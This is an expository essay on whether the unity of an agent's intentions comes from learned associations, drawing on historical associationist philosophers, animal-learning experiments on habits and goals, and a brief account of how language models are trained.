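# Is the unity of an agent's intentions built from learned associations?

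## What it means for an agent's intentions to be unified

An agent is a being that can act, and an intention is a state that settles what the agent will do and then guides the action. People hold many intentions at once, such as to finish a letter, to be civil to a neighbour and to retire at sixty. These mostly fit together, and the person seems to act from a single will. Yet behaviour comes from many processes running side by side, most of them shaped by learning. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since Hume's day about how much association can explain. In the case of the will, they disagree about whether its apparent unity is only the combined effect of learned associations, or whether something else, such as a representation of goals, a plan or a shared cause, holds the intentions together. The question now also arises for language models, the systems behind chat assistants,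 because nearly all their behaviour comes from training.

The example used throughout is a woman who has smoked for twenty years and has resolved to stop. Her hand still moves towards her pocket when she drinks coffee, finishes a meal or hears a colleague's lighter click. She wishes to be healthy, but on Sunday night she went further than wishing and resolved never to smoke again. When the colleague offers her a cigarette on Wednesday and she shakes her head, she feels that she is refusing on purpose. Perhaps a single will underlies the wish, the resolution and the feeling, and restrains her responses to the cues. Or perhaps all of these are separate products of her history that happen to result in a refusal this time.

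### Associations, dispositions and intentions

An association is a learned link by which one state (a perception, an idea, an act) tends to bring about another, and experience changes how strong the link is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares it to a footpath that gets firmer with each use. Mandelbaum and Millière's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as one state activating another directly, with no rule or inference in between. Someone whose idea of a toucan calls up the idea of green has not thereby judged that any toucan is green. Likewise, a smoker's association between coffee and cigarettes does not contain the opinion that a cigarette would go well with the coffee.

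Reasons do not change associations either. Someone offered $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would still associate them. On the standard view, only two procedures weaken an association. In extinction, the cue keeps appearing without what used to follow it. In counterconditioning, the cue is paired with something of the opposite value. Even extinction may leave the old association in place and add a competing one, since extinguished responses sometimes return. So the smoker may still associate coffee with cigarettes after a year of drinking it without smoking.

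A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The stock case is a fragile glass, and the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) runs: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Packing material makes trouble for this. A well-packed glass would not break if struck, yet it still seems fragile; the packing masks the disposition without removing it. A resolution might work like packing, so that the urge to smoke remains and no longer gets as far as the hand. It might instead remove the urge. On Wednesday both would look like the same shake of the head. (Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, and say it is disposed to break when struck without packing. On that reading the smoker has swapped a broad disposition for a narrower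 one.)

When we ascribe a disposition to something, we say what would happen but leave largely open what inside the thing would cause it. David Lewis's revised analysis requires some intrinsic property that would help cause the result, but it doesn't require several dispositions to share the same property. So a long, orderly list of a person's tendencies could reflect one inner state that produces many of them, or it could just summarize unrelated tendencies.

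According to Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately. Intentions also involve dispositions, but they have a more specific role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms: intention for the future (on Sunday the smoker intends to refuse), the intention with which someone acts (she chews gum with the intention of keeping her mouth busy), and intentional action (she refuses intentionally). Michael Bratman starts from intention for the future. On his account, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and gives the agent a starting point for reasoning about means. A wish does none of this reliably. The wish for health could be the woman's strongest and still commit her to nothing, whereas the resolution requires her to work out what she will do at Friday's party.

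Some philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intention is a state. They hold that to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it, however feebly. The smoker is an awkward case for them because she intends *not* to do something, and it is hard to name an action she is in the process of doing while she sits at her desk not smoking. Treating the intention as a state avoids this difficulty.

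### Three kinds of unity

At any one time, the woman's intentions are unified if they fit together, that is, if she can carry out all of them, given what she believes, and she intends whatever she thinks necessary for her ends. Over time, they are unified if the resolution she made on Sunday still settles what she does on Friday. There is unity of authorship if she experiences her various acts as ones she is producing and controlling, which psychologists call the sense of agency. In ordinary life these three kinds of unity mostly occur together, but they can occur separately.

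Suppose a woman resolves to stop smoking and keeps that resolution for months without wavering. Throughout that time she also keeps an older intention to spend August at her brother's cabin, where the two of them always smoke on the porch. She has never considered the two intentions together, and she cannot carry out both. Her intentions are not unified because they don't fit together, even though both have lasted and she regards both as entirely hers.

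Now suppose that her intentions are perfectly coherent within each day. On Monday she intends to stop, throws out the lighter and warns her friends. On Tuesday she intends to smoke, buys a carton and looks up which cafés have terraces. Each choice feels like her own, but her intentions don't last from one day to the next. People use "weakness of will" both for acting against one's better judgment and for failing to keep a resolution. If by Tuesday she has changed her mind about what is best, she has abandoned her resolution without acting against her better judgment. A different smoker might judge for years that she ought to stop but never resolve to, so she acts against her judgment every day without breaking a resolution.

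An agent can lack the feeling of authorship while the other parts of her unity remain intact. By spring, the woman refuses cigarettes automatically. She waves the packet away in the middle of a sentence and learns that she has turned down a cigarette only from her colleague's remark. Something was still integrating her behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the great majority of automatic acts are routines that serve longer-term intentions, like the small movements of someone driving a car. The feeling of authorship can also occur without control. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected illusions of this kind and concluded that conscious intentions only preview our acts and do not cause them. His critics can grant that feeling and control sometimes occur separately, and reply that conscious intentions may still cause most of what people do.

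Authorship in this sense differs from approval. A smoker who gives in to a craving may feel fully in control as she lights the cigarette and still wish she didn't have the craving.

These invented cases show that fit, persistence and felt authorship are different properties, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Experiments would have to determine whether separate mechanisms produce them in real brains.

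### Where intentions come from and how they work now

Two claims about association are easily confused. The *origin claim* is that associative learning formed the mechanisms of intention, so pairings, repetitions and rewards in the woman's past explain why she can now resolve, plan and refuse. The *operation claim* is that her behaviour now comes from separate learned links that nothing further integrates. Proving the first claim does not prove the second, because the same learning history can produce either separate links or a system that integrates them.

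Mandelbaum and Millière give the example of a child whose father makes dinner every time he comes home. The child may form only an association, so that his arrival makes her think of dinner, or she may come to believe that *if* he is home, dinner will come soon. The same experience can produce either one, but the belief can combine with her other beliefs in a way that the association cannot. If she learns that the oven is broken, for example, she can work out that tonight will be different.

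A second case is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The field descends directly from the psychology of animal conditioning. Some of these programs learn only how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation, while others learn a model of their surroundings. One system for Atari video games trained a neural network to predict the next frames of the game and the expected rewards, then used those predictions to practice choosing moves. The network learned from associations between actions, observations and rewards, but Mandelbaum and Millière point out that it might be misleading to call the result a set of unstructured pairings.

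An association can also replace an inference. In her first week, the smoker may reason each time that she has stopped and this is a cigarette, so she should refuse it. After several hundred repetitions, the sight of the packet may prompt her to refuse without any reasoning.

The way neurons are connected would not settle whether the unity of an agent's intentions is built from learned associations. A network of weighted connections can carry out a program that follows rules, so a brain could be entirely associative at the level of its neurons while its thinking is not.

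Evidence against the operation claim has to come from behaviour that associations alone can't easily explain, such as a sudden change after one piece of news, since associations don't respond to reasons. Social psychologists have found something like this in implicit attitudes, the likes and dislikes that tests measure without asking for an opinion, which the field has usually treated as associations. Participants read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it. When they learned that he was saving people from a fire, their attitude to him went from negative to positive at once. Mandelbaum's survey is not neutral, since he has argued that such attitudes are not associative, and warming to a stranger is very different from resolving to give up cigarettes. Still, implicit attitudes were supposed to be the clearest case for associationism, and if they respond to evidence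 this quickly, the operation claim needs an argument even for them.

### What an aggregate can be

If the woman's will is an aggregate of learned links, it could be a mere sum or an organised system. In a sum, each link has its own strength. Coffee pushes her towards a cigarette, the memory of her father's cough pushes her away, and her action depends on the total. Removing one link would leave the strength of the others unchanged. In an organised system, the links affect one another, so the presence of her children might weaken all the smoking cues together.

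The Encyclopedia of the Sciences of Learning describes a related dispute among associationists, between "mechanical" and "chemical" conceptions of association. In the mechanical conception, the components of a complex thought keep their identity, whereas in the chemical conception they merge into something not reducible to them, as hydrogen and oxygen do in water.

Treating learned associations as a pure sum explains even rats' behavior poorly. In Leon Kamin's blocking experiments, published in 1969, a rat first learned that a light predicts a shock. Then a sound came on together with the light, again followed by the shock. When later tested with the sound alone, the rat had not learned that the sound predicts anything. What it learned about one cue depended on what another cue had already led it to expect. Present-day associative theories also include inhibitory links, through which one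 state can suppress another. These theories already describe systems, so an argument against the pure sum does not refute them.

The difficulty for the associationist arises when the system is organised enough for one state to strengthen or weaken a whole family of links, as the resolution might weaken the effect of every cue for smoking. That state is then doing the integrating that the operation claim rules out, and the two sides may disagree about little more than whether to call it an association.

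### The main positions

*Associationists* hold that learned links together produce the unity of an agent's intentions, and that nothing else is needed to integrate them. The pure version of associationism, in which association explains learning, thinking, mental structure and its physical basis, is an idealisation that perhaps no one has ever held.

Planning theorists, chiefly Bratman, hold that an agent's intentions are unified by plans, which people settle in advance and then keep consistent and stable. This view is compatible with the claim that unity originates in learned associations, because a person could acquire the capacity to plan entirely by association.

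*Constitutive theorists* hold that unity is a condition of being an agent at all, so a sufficiently scattered set of motives would not be an agent. David Velleman comes close to this view. He argues that the desire to act in accordance with reasons can play the agent's part because an agent cannot disown it. Alfred Mele objects that agents deliberate and decide, while desires do neither.

*Interpretationists* hold, roughly following Daniel Dennett, that it is right to ascribe intentions to something when doing so predicts its behaviour well. On this view, unity is a feature of the pattern a good interpreter finds. Most defenders of the standard causal theory of action also require the right internal states.

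### How a language model is made

With language models, the origin claim is hardly in dispute, since training on examples sets the strengths of the network's connections, but the operation claim is wide open. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how documents such as news articles, code and forum threads continue. The resulting base model can already serve as a crude assistant if given the right prompt, meaning the text it is to continue. One early prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant", followed by a user's request, and the model continued the script. Post-training then adjusts the network on such dialogues to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful or inaccurate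 ones less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvements to techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. As a finished model processes a text, the network's units take on numerical values, its internal activations, which researchers can search for patterns and alter. Some patterns are strongly active when the model processes text in which people are being sarcastic or secretive. Marks and colleagues report that injecting such a pattern into the activations makes the assistant sarcastic or secretive as well.

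## How the associationists built the will out of habits

Between the 1730s and the 1880s, several writers tried to explain the will with little more than sensations, movements and the associations between them. Some mainly defended the origin claim by describing how a child with no will could acquire one. Others also said what the adult will is, and came close to making the operation claim.

### Hume's bundle

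In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that when he looked for his self, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, light, hatred or pain, and never anything that had them. He concluded that a person is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions", constantly changing. Because these perceptions resemble and cause one another, the mind passes easily from one to the next, and we mistake that passage for a single lasting thing.

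Hume treated the will as one more perception in the bundle. *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise*, defines it as "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly start a new movement or thought. On this view, the smoker's will on Wednesday is her feeling of refusing on purpose. Hume thought this feeling counted as a cause, because for him a cause is just something that its effect regularly follows, and movements regularly follow volitions. He denied only that anyone can perceive in herself a power that forces the hand to move.

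Hume claimed that he had changed the accepted account of matter but not that of the will. A later article, *The Will as Impression*, calls this claim false, and it's hard to disagree. Philosophers had usually treated the will as a faculty that produces acts, and Hume redefined it as something we feel.

Hume's definition of the will also mentions a "we" who knowingly start the movement, but it is unclear how a bundle of perceptions could start anything. A hiccup and a refusal occur in the same bundle, so belonging to the bundle doesn't distinguish what we start from what happens to us. Hume's best hint at an answer is his comparison, elsewhere in the *Treatise*, of the soul to a commonwealth, which remains the same while its members and even its laws change, because ties of government and subordination connect the members. But a commonwealth is more than a bundle, since the same citizens could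 live under a different constitution. In an appendix, Hume admitted that he could not explain what unites our successive perceptions in one consciousness.

### Hartley's harpsichord player

In *Observations on Man* (1749), the English physician David Hartley described how a will could develop. He proposed that sensations are vibrations in the brain and nerves that leave behind a tendency to fainter vibrations of the same kind, and that vibrations that often occur together come to trigger one another. The physiology was wrong, but his account of action doesn't depend on it.

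A baby's fingers close when something touches its palm, a movement Hartley called automatic. Often the baby is looking at a favourite toy as its hand closes, and after enough repetitions the sight of the toy alone closes the hand. The same then happens with the nurse's word "grasp", with the sight of her closed fist, and with the baby's idea of its own hand. Eventually a state of mind, the will to grasp, produces the movement at once, and the movement is now voluntary. Hartley did not have to add a faculty of will, because the will to grasp is linked to the movement by association, just as the sight of the toy is.

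Voluntary movements can become automatic again. A beginner at the harpsichord reads each note and moves each finger by a separate act of will. With practice, each movement brings on the next, until the player can think about something else. Hartley called such movements "secondarily automatic". The smoker has acquired them twice, once in learning to light a cigarette and once in learning to wave the packet away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hartley places "decomplex" actions at the far end of his range. These are made up of actions that are already complex, as the performance of a whole piece of music is.

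Some psychologists took the intelligence of such performances as proof of unconscious volitions. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), replied that the player may be conscious of each movement too briefly to remember it, or that this consciousness may have split off from the rest of the player's consciousness. In either case, a player's failure to remember deciding to move a finger is poor evidence that a chain of associations alone moved it.

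### Bain's four steps

Hartley began with reflexes, which have a trigger, whereas Alexander Bain, in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), began with movements that nothing outside the body prompts. Bain was a Scottish professor of logic whose two volumes on the mind were the standard British text for almost half a century, according to the site Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy.

Bain's sequence starts with *spontaneous movement*. A rested, well-fed infant kicks and waves its arms without any aim, because its nervous system is discharging energy. Bain's account requires some of these movements to occur in isolation, because a child whose arm only ever moved along with everything else could never learn to control it separately.

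*Accidental relief* comes next. Suppose the infant is cold, and its restless movements happen to bring it up against a warm body. Bain proposed a law of self-conservation, by which pleasure raises the body's vital energy and pain lowers it. The movement that brought warmth therefore continues, and a movement that hurts dies away. Bain recognised that soothing pleasures seem to be exceptions, since they calm a creature instead of rousing it. So far the infant has learned nothing, because the law only prolongs a movement it made by chance.

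The third step is *retention of the link*. After several such coincidences, the feeling of cold becomes associated with the successful movement and brings it on without the flailing. Bain described the same process for thirst, sucking, chewing, pleasant smells, painful touches and the training of animals with a whip.

Finally, in *command by an idea*, the learned connections transfer to new uses. The child moves on a word of command, then copies movements it sees, and then moves a limb just by wishing to. By this stage the idea of the movement starts it, a link that James later made central to his own theory of the will. Ideas of pleasure and pain can also serve as motives, so an adult can act to avoid a pain that hasn't begun.

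Bain thought the will had direct power only over muscles. A smoker can't switch off her craving, but she can walk out of the café and turn her thoughts to her father's cough. Bain defined a resolution as an action held back until its time comes. He described human life as a train of resolutions and observed that those extending over long periods are liable to fall through. This is understandable because, when the craving comes, it is a present feeling, while the damaged lungs are an idea that has to be vivid enough to outweigh it.

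In his chapter on free will, Bain held that the self can only mean the sum of a person's motives. He treated "I" as a collective name, like "the crowd", and denied that there is a further chooser who looks over the motives and picks one. But he did think consciousness was unified, and he explained its unity by the body. On his account, every feeling spreads through the brain and stirs the face, limbs and organs. Since the eyes, ears and hands can't all serve different feelings at once, feelings have to take turns. For example, a soldier in the heat of battle may not feel his wound until later.

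This is an ingenious way to explain unity without a self, but it covers only one kind of unity. It explains why feelings come one at a time, but not why the acts they lead to should fit together.

### Ribot's jury

In *The Diseases of the Will* (1915 English edition; first published in Paris in 1883), the French psychologist Théodule Ribot studied the will through its breakdowns. He assumed that every state of consciousness tends to turn into movement, so he needed to explain why an angry man doesn't always hit someone.

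His answer was another learned link. Adults stop a child's anger with threats and reproofs, which arouse fear, and fear depresses all activity. After enough repetitions, anger itself brings on the state that checks it. Because of years of such training, a cool thought about duty can end an adult's rage.

When several tendencies compete, Ribot said, the one that agrees with the rest of the person at that moment wins. If someone suggests that he kill a friend, the idea conflicts with his other tendencies and he doesn't act on it. In a murderer, the same idea fits with hatred or greed. The strongest motive is therefore never the whole cause of an act, so Ribot did not explain acts by simply adding up motives. Character gives the will its unity, which he called "the concrete unity of a consensus". He also insisted that the self is a true cause, even though heredity, education and experience have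 produced it.

This unity comes in degrees. Ribot put Caesar, Michelangelo and St Vincent de Paul at the top, because each had one passion that everything else served. Below them are people whose steady aims sometimes lapse, and then people who alternate between two dominant aims, which he thought might be the most common type. At the bottom are patients who have only one whim after another.

The clinical evidence for treating the will as a coordination is that it breaks down in a regular order. In one form of progressive paralysis, patients at first walk vigorously straight ahead but hesitate when turning round. Later they can barely walk at all. In aphasia, the loss of speech after brain damage, patients lose reasoned language first, then exclamations, and only rarely gestures. The abilities that are most complex and were acquired last fail first. This is decent evidence that the control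 of movement has layers. But Ribot admitted that things become vague and uncertain when one turns from movement to purely mental life, which includes resolutions.

His best-known claim is that the conscious "I will" records this coordination but doesn't help produce the act. He compared it to a jury's verdict, which results from long pleadings and is in law only a statement. Patients with the disorder abulia make the statement, saying that they will do something, but then don't do it.

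Abulia shows that "I will" is not enough to produce an act, but not that it contributes nothing when an act does follow. The comparison with a jury also works against Ribot. A verdict results from the evidence and the pleadings, but it still determines whether the prisoner goes to jail or goes home. Similarly, the smoker's "I won't smoke again" may result from her tendencies and still change what she does next, for instance by making her warn her friends.

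### A series that is aware of itself

John Stuart Mill, an associationist himself, found a serious difficulty in the associationist view of the mind in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He had analysed matter as a permanent possibility of sensation, and he asked whether the mind could likewise be a series of feelings with a background of possible feelings. Memory was the obstacle because, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning, to remember a feeling is to believe that *I* had it, which is more than believing that it occurred. The series would therefore have to be aware of itself as having a past and a future. Mill thought that either the mind is something other than the series, or we must accept the paradox that a series of feelings can be aware of itself as a series. He called the fact inexplicable and eventually granted the self a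 reality of its own.

Expectation raises the same problem as memory, so the problem affects intentions too. When the smoker resolves on Sunday to refuse a cigarette at Friday's party, she has to think of the woman at the party as herself.

Immanuel Kant had given a more general argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). The senses can supply several items, but not the fact that they belong together. To represent them as belonging together, someone has to combine them. That requires a single consciousness that has all of them, because if one mind has A and another has B, neither thinks of A with B. So combining the items can't produce the unity of consciousness, because it already depends on that unity. This is awkward for an associationist, who says that coffee and cigarettes become linked by occurring together, because they must already have occurred together for a single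 consciousness.

James imagined twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or packed together, and however hard each man thinks about his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James wrote that associationists who say an idea of *a* and an idea of *b* make up an idea of *a* and *b* together are confusing the sum of two squares with the square of a sum. For example, 3² + 4² is 25, but (3 + 4)² is 49. If a hundred feelings did give rise to a consciousness of the whole group, he argued, that consciousness would be a hundred-and-first feeling that nobody could deduce from the others.

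### Does control have to be unified too?

These arguments concern awareness of a whole, and they don't carry over directly to control. James held that things combine only by acting on something other than themselves. Muscle fibres, for example, produce a joint pull because they are attached to one tendon. If they were detached, each could contract as hard as before with no joint result. In action, the links plainly have something to act on, since the coffee, the lighter and the memory of the cough all bear on the same hand. Their effects can therefore combine in one movement even if the links don't combine into a single awareness.

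James also accepted that the brain combines a great deal. He suggested that rapid nerve impulses merge into slower processes on their way to the cortex, like a file of men who bunch up as they cross one bog after another. He was arguing against the idea that feelings merge by themselves, so an associationist who links brain processes rather than feelings can accept everything he says about the twelve men. The same associationist can also answer Kant, at least about learning. Conditioning works even in sea slugs, and two brain processes can become linked because they were active together in one nervous system, whether or not anyone was aware of both.

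Still, a shared hand guarantees only that one movement happens at a time. The movements might undo one another, just as men pulling the same cart might not take it anywhere sensible. Suppose, though, that the twelve men can hear each other, and that each has learned to ease off when the cart veers towards his side. The cart now stays on the road, although no one is directing it. If the men can't hear each other, it goes into the ditch, even though each is as strong as before. The organisation is therefore a real fact that a list of the men and their strengths leaves out, and it allows control to be unified without a single controller. Hume's commonwealth and Ribot's consensus are earlier versions of this reply, which seems right as far as it goes.

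It's less clear that learned links can supply all the organisation an agent needs. They could supply some of it, as in Ribot's account of anger, where one tendency comes to check another after the two have often occurred together. But the smoker has never considered her two clashing intentions together, to stop smoking and to spend August on the porch of her brother's cabin, so no link between them has had a chance to form. Even if one did form, it would only make her think of the porch when she thinks of stopping. To see that she can't carry out both intentions, she has to represent them together and make a single judgment that they conflict.

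At this point Kant's and James's arguments do apply to control. A passing thought is enough to represent both intentions, without a soul or a permanent self, and the ability to have such thoughts might be learned. But if she cancels the trip because of that thought, an association that merely reminded her of the cabin would not explain why she cancels it.

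## How learned links come to serve a goal

If the woman gives up August at the cabin because smoking there would break her resolution, she is acting for a goal, whereas a bare association between coffee and cigarettes involves none. Psychologists have studied this difference mostly in hungry rats that press levers for food. An experimenter can change what pressing the lever produces, or how much the rat wants it, and see whether the rat's pressing changes too.

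### A rule for how links grow

In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how much an association changes on each occasion:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link from a cue, such as a light, to an outcome, such as food, and ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β depends on the outcome. Together they set the speed of learning. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials when the outcome doesn't occur. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and represents how strongly the animal already expects the outcome.

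Suppose αβ is 0.2, λ is 1 and the light is new. On the first trial the link gains 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.20. On the second it gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.16 and reaches 0.36. On the third it gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.36), or about 0.13, and reaches 0.49. The gains shrink because the food is less surprising each time. If the food then stops, λ drops to zero and the link loses about 0.10 on the next trial.

The rule also explains Kamin's blocking experiments. Once the light's strength has reached 1, a sound presented with it gains 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the rat learns nothing about the sound. But the rule covers only how strongly one thing leads an animal to expect another, not what the animal does about it.

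### Acting with no goal in mind

Some behaviour looks purposeful but isn't. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus came before food, and that pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The stimulus stopped being a signal for food, and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Changes in V account for this pattern, since each missed meal weakens the link between stimulus and food and each meal restores it. A bird that understood that pecking cancelled the food would have stopped for good.

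The pigeon's link runs from a cue to food, whereas habits are usually thought to depend on links from a situation to an act. According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens the link between an act and the situation in which the agent performed it, so that the situation later prompts the act. The smoker may reach for her pocket when she has coffee because nicotine has followed that movement thousands of times. The nicotine strengthened the link, but the link contains no information about nicotine. If coffee is also linked, more weakly, to reaching for a biscuit, she will reach for her pocket because that link is stronger, and she will have selected an act without representing a goal.

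*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* points out that such a link works regardless of what the agent now wants or what she now believes the act will bring. It also argues that a habitual act is still directed at an outcome, because links of this kind exist to bring back past rewards. That is fair in the same sense that a heart beats to pump blood. But the purpose then lies in how the link arose, and nothing in the agent has to represent it.

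### Two criteria for acting intentionally

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for saying that an animal acts intentionally. First, the act must depend on the animal's knowledge that the act causes a certain outcome, a criterion the pigeon fails. Second, the act must depend on a desire for that outcome. Together, the knowledge and the desire must make the act a rational way to get what the animal wants. Experimenters can test the first criterion by changing whether the act causes the outcome, and the second by changing how much the animal wants it.

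Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes, because one can always revise some background assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, but said they had meant their criteria to be useful in practice. They worried that people explain behaviour by beliefs and desires so naturally that they could do it even for a sunflower turning towards the sun, and that such an explanation tells us little until someone specifies when to give it up.

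A harder case for the criteria is an intention or desire that causes an act without making sense of it. Suppose the smoker's longing to be healthy makes her so nervous that she lights a cigarette. Her desire caused the act, but the act would not meet the criteria. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such cases probably occur, but ask how anyone could tell them apart from behaviour caused by states that aren't about anything. That seems a good answer for pigeons, but a smoker can at least tell us what she was nervous about.

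### What rats do when the food goes bad

The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. Experimenters usually do this with lithium chloride, which makes the rat nauseous after eating. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control group.

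No food came during the test. If it had, a rat could have learned then that pressing led to something nasty, and this would also have weakened a link from the situation to the act. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference between the groups, because the control group had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong. The rats acquired the aversion away from the lever, so it couldn't have weakened any link from the lever to pressing. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

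Christopher Adams (1982) then varied the amount of practice. One group of rats earned food with 100 presses and another with 500 before he devalued the food. Only the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less in the test, while the others pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued (recounted in Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, 2011). This is the classic evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

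However, other experimenters found that rats that could choose between two responses, each earning a different food, still took account of the food's value after extensive training. Perhaps getting two foods kept the rats attentive to how each one tasted. To test this, Klossek and colleagues trained 42 children aged three and four to touch two butterfly pictures on a screen, each of which started clips from a different cartoon. Half the children could choose between the butterflies on every trial, and the rest saw one butterfly at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times, and let the children touch either butterfly for a minute with no clips playing. Children who had trained with a choice preferred the butterfly for the fresher cartoon, while the others touched both regardless of which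 cartoon had become boring.

Training lasted only about six minutes, so long practice cannot explain the second group's insensitivity. Having alternatives while learning seems to matter in its own right. In *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) argue against the long-standing idea that agents keep track of outcomes as long as they can see reward rise and fall with their own rate of responding. They tested this idea in rats rewarded at intervals of time.

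In some experiments, practice doesn't weaken goal-directed control. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021) that rats who earned food by the number of presses they made stayed sensitive to the food's value, and that this sensitivity appeared to grow. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater report that rats who practised a sequence of acts for 20 days and rats who practised for 60 were equally goal-directed on a global measure. An act can therefore become automatic without becoming a habit in the strict sense. For example, Hartley's harpsichord player may no longer attend to her fingers, but she would presumably stop playing if the audience left.

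### Breaking the connection between act and outcome

The test for the belief criterion is contingency degradation, in which the experimenter keeps the food as valuable as before but makes the act pointless. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Pressing is still followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer changes the chance of getting one, since 5% − 5% = 0. Rats press less. If free pellets become likelier than earned ones, so that pressing reduces the food they get, rats stop pressing even faster. Balleine adds in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that people's judgments of how strongly an act causes its outcome change in the same way.

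When a rat has learned two acts that earn different foods, giving it one of the foods for free reduces only the act that earned that food. This effect is too specific for a defender of links from situations to acts to explain by saying that free food also rewards whatever else the rat is doing, such as grooming, which then crowds out pressing. More grooming would crowd out both acts, not just one.

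The result is still compatible with associations in general, though. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts it if the rat has a link from the act to the food and the box it sits in also counts as a cue. If free pellets have raised the link from the box to food to a strength of 0.8, a rewarded press adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04 to a new link from pressing to food, instead of the 0.20 it would add without the free pellets. To pass this test, a rat must have learned something about what its act brings, and a link may be enough for that.

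Wanting also involves learning. According to *Animal emotion*, Bernard Balleine (1992) trained rats that weren't hungry to press for protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution, foods they had never met before. He then made some of the rats hungry and tested them all without rewards. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Only rats that had previously eaten one of the foods while hungry adjusted their pressing to its new value. Dickinson and Dawson had likewise found that a change from hunger to thirst altered how much rats worked for sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

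A bodily need affects a goal-directed action only after the animal has learned what the outcome is worth to it in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning. If people are similar, a smoker who hasn't smoked for a year could go on valuing cigarettes as she did when she last enjoyed one, until she tries one and finds it foul.

### Failing to give people habits

If repetition turned human actions into habits as it did in Adams's rats, researchers should be able to produce a habit in the laboratory in a few days. By 2018 only one published experiment had done so. Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for snacks for one or three days, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing the key for that snack.

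*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through extra practice. In one, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist by pressing a left or right foot pedal. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the wire to one wrist and told the students. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other, and the extra practice made no significant difference. In a second version, 72 people avoided an unpleasant noise after 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 79%, and the group with the most practice was as flexible as the group with the least. No habits appeared in a coin task, in which 43 people practised some responses 32 times and others 160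 times, or in two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of training. But even after a single day of training, most of their participants hadn't reduced their pressing for the snack they were full of. The teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that three days of training add nothing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced food with money. Their 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same, and then read that gold would now reduce their winnings. Again, the length of training made no difference to how much people cut back. About two thirds sharply reduced their pressing for the losing picture, and this group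 was larger after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). Participants who rated the losing picture as less unpleasant also changed their behaviour less, and the team found a similar relation when it reanalysed data from the two earlier snack studies.

This correlation was modest, at 0.32 in the new data and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the old, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. Still, the experiment makes it much less plausible that people form full-strength habits in one session. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits with the other test, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

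People do still have habits. In experiments that forced people to respond very fast, they made practised responses that were no longer right, but the same people responded correctly when they had more time. The habit may still be present but overridden by a slower process, which raises the question of how the two kinds of control interact. Links from situations to acts can't by themselves explain why, when people have time, a simple act stays responsive to what they now want even after hundreds of repetitions.

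### From the idea of an outcome to the act

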